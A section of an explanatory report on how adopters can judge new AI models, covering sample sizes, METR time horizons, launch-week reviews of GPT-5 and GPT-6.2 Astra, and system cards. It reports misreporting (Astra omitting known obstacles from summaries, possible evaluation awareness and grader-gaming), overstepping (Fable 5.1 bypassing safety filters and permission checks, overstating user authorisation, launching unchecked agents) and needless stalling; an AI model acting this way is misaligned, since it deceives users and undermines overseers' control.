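Users also have to recognise a failure before they can count it. If they notice only a fraction *d* of failures, a week of *n* tasks without a noticed failure limits the true rate to about 3/(*nd*). In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges approved about 30% of wrong programs even before the disputed training. At that rate, 60 tasks without a noticed failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. For a user who notices only a quarter of failures, the limit is about 20%. More hours of use don't correct this if they keep missing the same kind of mistake.

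### Reliability has several dimensions

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would leave out much of what adopters need to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure these with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Examples of what they measured |
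|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Success or failure, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, failing tools, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Whether stated confidence matches results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad is the harm? | Wrong refunds, skipped identity checks |

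The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier study had checked for errors. They ran each model five times on every task. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

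The researchers score consistency of outcome as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes give a score of 1 and four give 0.36. Five failures also give 1, since a model that always fails is perfectly consistent. They designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from ability.

One study found that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the same request was reworded. Someone who phrases requests in her own way all week would learn little about how a model responds to other wordings.

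But the overall score may understate progress. It leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately so that a good average can't hide rare disasters, and recent models broke far fewer rules. Most models scored near the top of the scale for coping with failed tools and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. The consistency score also rewards taking the same steps in the same order, which matters to an auditor but not to most people who want a report written. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, improved noticeably.

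The test was also narrow, with two benchmarks and one harness for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. The results are stronger evidence for measuring reliability separately from accuracy than for any estimate of how reliable today's models are.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability required of an agent should depend on how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

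### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks that run each task several times can report pass@*k*, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^*k*, the share on which all *k* succeed. Pass@*k* suits a mathematician who can check proofs and needs only one that works, while pass^*k* suits a company whose agent must handle every refund correctly.

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it succeeds five times in a row 59% of the time and 20 times in a row only 12% of the time. But a 90% average could also come from a model that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth. Its pass^*k* would stay at 90% however many times it repeated each task. Users would find this model much easier to work with, because they could learn which tasks to do themselves.

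Real models fall in between. METR runs each task in its software tests six times, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the results for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, on tasks of medium difficulty for it. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its scores would compare like this with those of a model that has a 50% chance on every task:

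| | GPT-5's pattern | 50% on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| All six attempts succeed | 34% | 2% |
| At least one of six succeeds | 66% | 98% |

A person who tries each task once can't tell these two models apart. Running ten varied tasks five times each would reveal the pattern, but those 50 runs would give a less precise estimate of the overall success rate than 50 different tasks would.

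### How long a task can a model do?

METR's time horizons address the problem of long tasks by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. Neither horizon measures how long a model can work alone.

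The two horizons can be far apart. When METR published GPT-5's, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that they were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's February 2026 estimates were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. Even at its 80% horizon, a model fails one time in five, and few professionals would accept such work without checking it.

GPT-5's time horizon is much shorter at higher reliability standards. Its two published values imply a *β* of about 0.8, and extending the curve puts the 95% horizon near four minutes and the 99% horizon near 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

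The curve is also least trustworthy there. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming such a regular curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who tests a model on five-minute software tasks may learn a fair amount about how it handles half-hour tasks but little about how it handles tasks that take an afternoon.

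Time horizon estimates for the strongest models have become very uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The difference from the February figure is consistent with METR's March correction of a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that plausible errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but hardly changed how fast they grow.

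By May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from a new set of tasks. Many of these are much longer, and most of their human completion times are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, but it doesn't give the success rate for the week-long tasks. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

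### From test tasks to real work

An adopter can't apply these results directly to her own tasks. METR's professionals came to each task without background knowledge, like new employees. A change that takes an experienced programmer half an hour in her own project might take a newcomer three hours, and the longer time is comparable to the horizon. Most of METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a result that software can check.

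Models do worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), although two of them top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

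In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. He calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for comparable models based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, but those estimates are extrapolations, not METR measurements. The comparison is also sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of what employees ask for can't be done as described, a model must succeed on 94% of everything else to reach 80% overall, so a few impossible requests could drastically shorten the 80% horizon even if the model were no worse.

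The gaps between kinds of work inside one company are more useful to an adopter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). By the formula for comparing two rates, about ten tasks of each kind would usually be enough to notice the difference between 79% and 25%.

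### Which questions fit into a week

A short test is a good way to find out what a model can do. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 just 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It also misread subtle instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. But the tasks were too few and too easy to establish the limit of its abilities.

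For questions about rates, the sample needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. These numbers assume independent tasks and a user who notices every failure:

| Question | Tasks needed | One person in a week? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it much better at one kind of my work than another (79% against 25%)? | about 10 of each | Yes |
| Does it fail fewer than one in ten of my usual tasks? | about 30, all clean | Yes |
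| Does it succeed 70% of the time, where the old model managed 40%? | about 40 per model | Yes, if the old model's record exists |
| Does it fail less than 1% of the time? | about 300, all clean | Only with automated checks |
| Does it fail 1% of the time, where the old model failed 2%? | about 2,300 per model | No |
| Does it cause serious harm in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks? | about 3,000, all clean | No |

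A team can ease some of these limits. Ten colleagues who each do 60 tasks could answer the 1% question in a week, if their work is varied and they report failures as carefully as successes. But their 600 tasks would still be far short of 3,000. They also couldn't find out in a week whether a contract clause the model drafted will hold up in a dispute next year, or how the model will handle kinds of work nobody has given it yet.

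## Have launch-week verdicts held up?

Launch-week verdicts have a mixed record, and several were about a different product from the one customers ended up using. Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra all drew strong opinions within days of release. People remember these launches because something went wrong, so the cases can illustrate how early verdicts fail or survive, but they can't establish how often either happens.

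### A ranking earned by another model

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model's high ranking on Chatbot Arena came from a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and never released. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of that ranking was relying on votes for a different version.

Voters did prefer the special version's answers, but adopters mistakenly applied that result to another model with almost the same name. They could have discovered the mistake without months of experience by checking the exact name of the version on the leaderboard.

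A preference ranking can also make a released model look better than it is. If the model wins around half its comparisons, its win rate after *n* votes has a standard error of about 50/√*n* percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about seven Elo points, so the rating's standard error is roughly 347/√*n*, or 11 points after 1,000 votes.

Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions, collects 1,000 votes on each and publishes only the best score. The highest of ten independent errors averages about 1.5 standard errors, so the published rating will be about 17 points too high on average. That is close to the 22-point gap between first and fourth place on Arena in March 2026.

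The effect of this kind of luck shrinks if the site keeps collecting votes on the chosen version. After 9,000 more votes, the expected excess falls from 17 points to under two. The ranking is therefore least trustworthy in launch week, when most people look at it.

More votes don't make a ranking a better guide to accuracy if the developer has picked the version whose style voters like best. Their preference is real and will last, but a friendlier or longer answer is no more likely to be correct. Users' thumbs-ups posed a similar problem in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. An adopter who wants a pleasant chat assistant can reasonably give such a ranking some weight, but it is weak evidence of how well a model will process insurance claims.

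### GPT-5 after three months

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to a poor reception. In ChatGPT, a component called a router was meant to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned first. The router malfunctioned around the launch, and some people who thought they were seeing GPT-5's best answers were seeing the fast model's.

A fault like this can easily spoil a first impression. Suppose the slow model answers 90% of hard questions correctly and the fast one 60%. If the router sends four in five hard questions to the slow model, users get correct answers to 84% of them. If it sends everything to the fast model, they get 60%, and someone who tries ten hard questions will see about four wrong answers instead of one or two. They would have no way to see from the screen that the router caused the extra errors.

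Some early testers of GPT-5 also withdrew their initial praise. Their first trials may have made the model look better than it was, or the released product may have behaved differently from the version they tested. Their change of mind alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Sean Goedecke recalls a consensus at launch that GPT-5 wasn't a strong model. But three months later he considered it very strong for agentic work and thought it had broken Anthropic's monopoly on agentic coding. His favourite was GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that was slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but, in his experience, solved more of the hard problems.

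This only partly reverses the launch verdict. Goedecke was judging a derived model as well as GPT-5 itself, and he used them to write software, while many of the disappointed users had been chatting with ChatGPT. Both he and those users could have been right about their own use. The launch consensus mainly misled programmers who took it to mean that they needn't try the model.

One reason Goedecke gives for the delay is that developers have a strong incentive to do well on benchmarks. He expects a large developer to release a model only if it beats competitors on some tests. If good and bad models both arrive with impressive scores, adopters can learn very little from those scores. This argument is strongest for the few results a developer chooses for its announcement, and weaker for benchmarks that outsiders choose in advance and run on every model.

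Real work is a better test, but it takes a lot of effort. Goedecke often has a model attempt a task while he does it himself. He loses little if the model fails, and he understands the problem well enough to judge the model's solution, but he still has to do the task. When he wrote the article, he was using older models for most of his work and deciding whether two newer ones were worth that effort. He therefore probably spent some of the three months on other models, so his experience doesn't show that a determined tester would need that long.

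He also suggests that people struggle to see improvement in a model that is already better than they are. A casual chess player loses to both an early-1980s program and a modern one, so the two may seem equally strong, although modern programs have about twice the rating. If he is right, a better model could easily disappoint people at launch, because they would notice its advantage only on problems that neither they nor the old model could solve.

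The same argument could excuse any disappointing release, and Goedecke admits that the explanation is underwhelming. It is more convincing with separate evidence of hidden strength, such as good results on hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The chess comparison also applies less to tasks with a clear result, because a programmer can tell that a program now works even if she couldn't have written it.

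### GPT-6.2 Astra on release day

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, alongside the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its model for the hardest projects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises the company's results. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. It beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, although Fable's result left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

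Testers' first verdicts were much worse. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after its release, according to the Chinese technology publication 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Ethan Mollick, who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable and odd, and saw no clear progress over its predecessor.

Theo Browne, a programmer with a large following among developers, gave the most detailed criticism, in a letter he had sent OpenAI before the release. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a critical article from another Chinese outlet, describes his main test, which was to rewrite the compiler for the programming language TypeScript in another language, Rust. Astra worked on it for seven days without making any improvements. It focused on an instruction to make the program smaller and slowed the compiler by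 56%. When Browne told it to work on speed instead, it spent four days without changing anything.

A week on a real project is a more demanding test than most launch reviews include, but it covers only one project. Browne had already spent more than $300,000 worth of tokens on the project without any OpenAI model making real progress, while Claude Opus had finished the job in under two weeks. Astra's failure is therefore decent evidence that Opus suits this project better, but weak evidence that Astra is worse than earlier OpenAI models, since they had failed too.

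He also complained about how Astra stops to ask questions. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) quotes Browne's example of asking for a new level for the game Outer Wilds. Two hours into the job, the model stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files an internal reviewer should write to. No user could have known the answer. Browne eventually set up another agent just to check whether Astra was stuck on a question like this.

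Browne also praised Astra as an excellent reviewer that caught problems other models missed, and he rated it world-class at 3D work and games. He liked how it used computers and found its code much improved. A reader who saw only his headline, that this was OpenAI's worst release ever, would have missed most of the information that could help them decide where to use it.

Willison's launch-day tests also had mixed results. He asked both new models to animate the city of Yonkers rising up as a giant robot and stomping around New York, and neither did it as well as Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. He then asked Astra to combine the two animations into one labelled video, and it did. Every similarly considered the new models efficient at tasks with clear limits, but thought they needed more judgement and follow-through for the work its staff most wanted help with.

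### Which version did the testers use?

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them, though he conceded that creative taste and ease of use still needed work (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is plausible because a seven-day test reported in a letter sent before release must have used an earlier version for at least part of the time.

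SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the risk that people could misuse the model for biological harm, confirms that OpenAI was still changing parts of the system during early access. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Customers wouldn't have noticed the difference, because every variant refused every request when the full production safeguards were on. The variants shared the same underlying model, so the update doesn't show that Astra became better at finishing projects.

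The order of events shows how little time anyone had with the final product:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets early access |
| 6 November | SecureBio receives updated launch candidates |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| About 13–14 November | OpenAI's last substantial changes begin, going by Sottiaux's account |
| 17 November | Public release, system card and first reviews |
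| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its findings |

SecureBio finished its careful outside assessment just as those last changes were beginning. Like a launch review, it may therefore describe a version that differs slightly from the one on sale. Sottiaux's account doesn't establish whether the changes affected anything SecureBio had measured.

Reviewers could reduce this problem by stating which version they tested and when, and by using release day to repeat the test that went worst. Browne couldn't have repeated his week-long project that quickly, but his request for a game level went wrong after two hours, so he or another tester could have run it several times on the released model by the next morning.

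### Did the complaints hold up?

OpenAI's own tests support one of the launch-week verdicts on Astra. Early testers said it abandoned work too soon and wrote summaries that were hard to understand. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on release day, reports that the new Astra left a known obstacle out of its final answer in 22.28% of coding tests, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. For example, a model might fail to find a file it needs, work around the gap, and report the job as finished without mentioning the missing file.

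This doesn't confirm everything the testers said. Users can at least tell that a model is stuck when it stops to ask a strange question, unlike when it fails to mention an obstacle. But in both cases, the model hasn't told the user what they need to know about unfinished work. The doubled rate came from repeatable tests, so it is better evidence than any number of launch-day anecdotes.

Testers could hardly have measured this change. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, they would have needed about 170 comparable tasks with each model, or 1,700 ordinary tasks with each if only one in ten runs into an obstacle. They would also have had to find the omissions, which are easy to miss if you rely on the final summary. The testers were right that something was wrong with Astra's reports, but they couldn't have known how often the problem occurred.

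OpenAI's other results were more favourable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the system card, reporting that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI also says in its launch post that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A programmer may therefore have a better experience using Astra in Codex than in another harness.

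These rates may not carry over well to normal use. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also notes OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. If Astra reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, the rate of omission in normal use could be higher than 22%. The rate could also be lower for people whose tasks rarely go wrong.

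In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published on 27 November, ten days after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) found that most feedback was still negative. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wants. By then people had been using the released version, so OpenAI's late changes can't have fixed everything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted at launch that the company had more to do to make the models pleasant to work with.

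The feedback Mowshowitz collected isn't a random sample, and some of it came from people who had probably read Browne or Shumer first. Ten days is much shorter than the three months Goedecke needed with GPT-5. The complaints about stalling and communication have held up so far, but it is too early to say whether users will learn to work around those problems.

Shumer's verdict that Astra was basically unusable has held up less well. Astra scored 62 on the overall index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, second to Fable 5.2 with 65. 极客公园 puts the average cost per task at $4 for Astra and $26.54 for Fable. Mowshowitz points out that Fable also scores 62 at a more reasonable effort level than the maximum. The two models are also level on Epoch AI's index. Astra set records on several other outside benchmarks, including a robotics test where it scored 41% against a previous best of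 20%.

Mowshowitz suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This could explain part of the gap between its scores and its reception, since many benchmarks use AI graders. It wouldn't explain Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where success depends on completing games whose rules players must work out for themselves, rather than on how an answer reads.

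Some of the gap may come from people and benchmarks rewarding opposite habits. On the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, Astra scored 37.6%, up from a previous best of 9.3%. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. An insurer may require a model to wait for permission, but a programmer who leaves one running overnight hates to find it waiting for an answer. It isn't clear that the same tendency causes both results, but one overall verdict would be a poor guide for both customers.

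新智元 goes further and blames the stalling on excessive safety training. That is possible, but neither Browne's examples nor the test results can establish it. A model might also stall because it misjudges what the user knows or loses track of the goal in a long task.

Browne made a more testable prediction. He expected excitement about Astra on day one, complaints about wasted tokens on day two, and a wave of posts by day five asking whether Sol was better or OpenAI had weakened Astra. By day 14, he expected most people to have dropped Astra as their default. He overestimated the first-day excitement, since Willison was already describing the buzz as "mixed" late on release day. Mowshowitz's account fits the general decline in enthusiasm that Browne predicted. Daily traffic from a gateway for early December would be the best check on whether most people dropped Astra, because it records what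 people use rather than what they post.

### When the product changes after the verdict

A sound verdict can become outdated even when the model keeps its name. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers over the preceding weeks. The faults were in the systems that ran the models, not in the models themselves, and they affected only some requests. Opinions formed before the faults were too favorable for the weeks that followed, while anyone who first tried Claude during those weeks could have blamed the model for a temporary problem.

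A fault can be rare per request and still affect most long jobs. If 5% of requests go wrong at random, an agent that makes 50 requests in a session has a 92% chance of getting at least one bad answer. But if the service keeps sending the same 5% of users to a broken server, those users get only bad answers and the rest notice nothing. Users' reports would then seem contradictory, and those who had no trouble might dismiss the complaints.

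This makes it hard to interpret posts claiming that a model has got worse since launch, like those Browne expected for Astra. Users may be giving the model harder work, noticing flaws they had overlooked while it was new, or getting a run of bad answers by chance. But the Claude faults are a good reason not to assume that these are the only explanations.

A small set of saved tasks would help distinguish a decline in the model from a change in users' mood. A team could run 30 tasks five times each in launch week, keep the outputs and settings, and repeat the runs when complaints begin. A fall in the pass rate from 90% to 70% would be hard to explain by mood. The team could still miss a fault that affected 1% of requests unless it ran many more tests.

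The published evidence can also change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, on 22 September, corrected the system card's report of the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Publishing such corrections is good practice, but a hospital that had copied the original numbers into its assessment would have needed to check the card's change log to find out.

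### From memorable cases to a rate

In all of these cases, people attached a verdict to a model's name when it applied to a particular set-up. Llama 4's ranking came from another version, and GPT-5's reputation came partly from a broken router. Some of Astra's reviewers used a build that OpenAI was still changing, and Claude's quality depended on the servers running it. Adopters who want to use someone else's verdict should first find out the exact version, date, settings and harness behind it.

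Specific observations also seem to have held up better than overall ratings. OpenAI's tests support the complaint that Astra leaves out important information about unfinished work, but its benchmark results make "unusable" look like an exaggeration. GPT-5's critics had good reason to complain about ChatGPT, but the general view that GPT-5 was a weak model was a poor guide for programmers. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and vague verdicts are also hard to disprove.

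Early verdicts probably seem less accurate in hindsight than they were, because people remember reversals better than confirmations. Hardly anyone writes an article three months later to say that a model is still decent but unexciting. Suppose 80 of 100 first verdicts held up, and people remember half of the reversals but only a tenth of the confirmations. They would recall ten reversals and eight confirmations, and conclude that launch-week verdicts are usually wrong, though only 20% were.

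To measure how often launch-week verdicts hold up, researchers would have to choose the launches before they know whether the verdicts were right. They could include every frontier model from a fixed list of developers over a year, and collect all reviews from a fixed list of reviewers in the first seven days. They would then turn each review into testable claims, such as "better than its predecessor at long coding jobs". For vague praise like "magical", they would have to ask the reviewer what results to expect from the model.

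After three months, people who hadn't seen the launch-week reviews would test the claims made in them. Asking the original reviewers isn't enough, because they may defend what they wrote or judge the model against newer rivals. The new testers should compare it with the models that were available at launch, if those can still be used. Researchers should also save a set of tasks and outputs from the first week and rerun the tasks three months later. If the results differ, the product has probably changed; otherwise, a reversed verdict more likely reflects what people have learned.

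The study would also need to compare early reviews with a simple forecast, such as that each new model will be slightly better than its predecessor at everything. Reviewers could be right 80% of the time and still add nothing if this forecast were right just as often. Comparing the accuracy of early reviews and outside benchmark scores would show which adopters should weight more heavily when the two disagree, as they did over Astra.

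A year of launches might barely be enough to tell whether launch-week verdicts hold up. Reviews of the same launch tend to share the same mistakes, so the number of launches matters much more than the number of reviews. If verdicts held up for 14 of 20 launches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. A study would need about 47 launches to have an 80% chance of distinguishing reviewers who are right 70% of the time from a coin toss.

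Every could start a smaller version now. It already publishes verdicts on most major launches, and its staff keep using many of the models afterwards. If each tester included a few checkable predictions in the launch review and someone else scored them three months later, readers would at least learn which testers to believe for which kinds of work.

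## What do launch documents tell adopters, and do they change reliance?

The developer has studied a new model for longer than any reviewer, so its system card could give adopters information that early reviews can't. Current cards contain useful warnings, but adopters have to find them among hundreds of pages written mainly for other purposes.

### Reading a card as an adopter

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers two configurations of one model: Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Suppose a lawyer opens it to decide whether Fable can draft research memos. Going by the contents list, these are the main chapters:

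| Chapter | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 |
| Cyberattack abilities and safeguards | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, bias | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 13 |
| Alignment, including honesty | 49 |
| Model welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The most relevant material for her is about five pages on honesty and hallucination and another five on professional tasks, including a legal benchmark. The chapter on the model's welfare is more than five times as long as either section.

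The executive summary gives her some of what she needs. It reports that the model is less likely than previous ones to ignore explicit constraints, hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it gives no rates for these failures, so "less likely" could mean a fall from 30% to 20% or from 3% to 2%. Every's testers still caught the model breaking length limits and inventing quotations.

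Anthropic also reports ways in which Mythos 5.1 got worse. It follows instructions to assert something it knows is false more often than recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. When it must answer factual questions from memory, it declines less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

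If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the new model must have added about as many wrong answers as right ones. Assuming the two models do equally well on the questions the old one answered, the new one is probably right only about half the time on those the old one declined. A lawyer who would have looked up the case after an "I don't know" now gets an answer that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

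A single accuracy figure can hide much larger differences. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives these results for two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Suppose a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as no answer. Per 100 questions, the total harm is 75*k* + 1 for o4-mini and 26*k* + 52 for the newer model. The newer model is therefore the better choice, despite its lower accuracy, whenever *k* is above 51/49, or about 1.04, meaning that a wrong answer is at least about 4% worse than no answer.

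Frontier models can improve overall but hallucinate more. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index in October but had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Argon, on a test of factual knowledge.

The Fable 5.1 summary reports that Anthropic, while monitoring internal use, found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model launched further agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

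Adopters still have to work out what such a rate means at their own scale. If a completion is one model response and an agent produces 50 per task, an organisation whose 500 employees each run 60 tasks a week would get 1.5 million completions a week, including up to 150 of these cases. The real number could be far lower, because 0.01% is a ceiling and Anthropic's staff use the model differently from most customers.

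The lawyer should also check which configuration each result describes. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and chose for each one whether to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. The two share weights, so a finding about honesty in Mythos probably applies to Fable too. But Fable's extra safeguards block some harmless requests, which might hinder a security engineer more than any change in honesty.

The contents list has no section on consistency across repeated runs, which an average score doesn't show, or on professional uses that Anthropic didn't test.

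### Useful warnings in unexpected places

Some of the most practical information about Fable 5.2, the November successor, is outside its system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models generate output up to 30% faster and that testers found them clearer than their predecessors. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has advice for when the model ends its turn before the work is done or repeats existing code instead of merging it. It also covers caution that builds up and instructions written for earlier models.

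Someone who plans to leave the model running overnight needs to know about early stopping more than about speed. But the guide is for troubleshooting, so it is more useful to developers who have already run into a problem than to those who want to know how often it occurs.

Tests of catastrophic risk can also produce findings that matter for ordinary work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a biological-risk exercise from the new card. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and 14 of 16 said so in another. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research only superficially related to the problem and overestimated how original minor variations were. A scientist planning to use the model for literature reviews would want to know this, but probably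 wouldn't look for it in a chapter about weapons.

The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave a more direct account of everyday failures. According to the blog post *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic drew on 886 real internal sessions, described six recurring failure patterns and examined five cases in detail. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts and bypassed restrictions without considering why they existed.

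If those sessions were a random sample, 886 would be enough to estimate the rate of a failure that occurs in 5% of sessions to within about 1.5 percentage points. One person would need months to collect that many sessions. On release day, developers could therefore publish failure rates that their customers can't measure until the next model is out.

### Short, late and corrected cards

Other cards are much less specific. The known-limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and timeouts but gives no rates, and it refers readers to the previous version's card for more. Flash is a smaller model, which may justify a shorter document. The section's one warning that a tax adviser could act on is that the model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some domains but only to January 2025 in others.

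Some cards have also arrived late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 without a card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was coming. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that it still hadn't appeared, although Google had promised this kind of disclosure at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Google delayed the detailed technical report until the series became generally available.

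Google's timing has improved since then. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. The company also says in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it provides more information than before. The list dates the Gemini 4 Argon card 13 October 2026, the same day Google published a post on its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The list gives the date of each card's latest update, so it can't always establish when a card first appeared.

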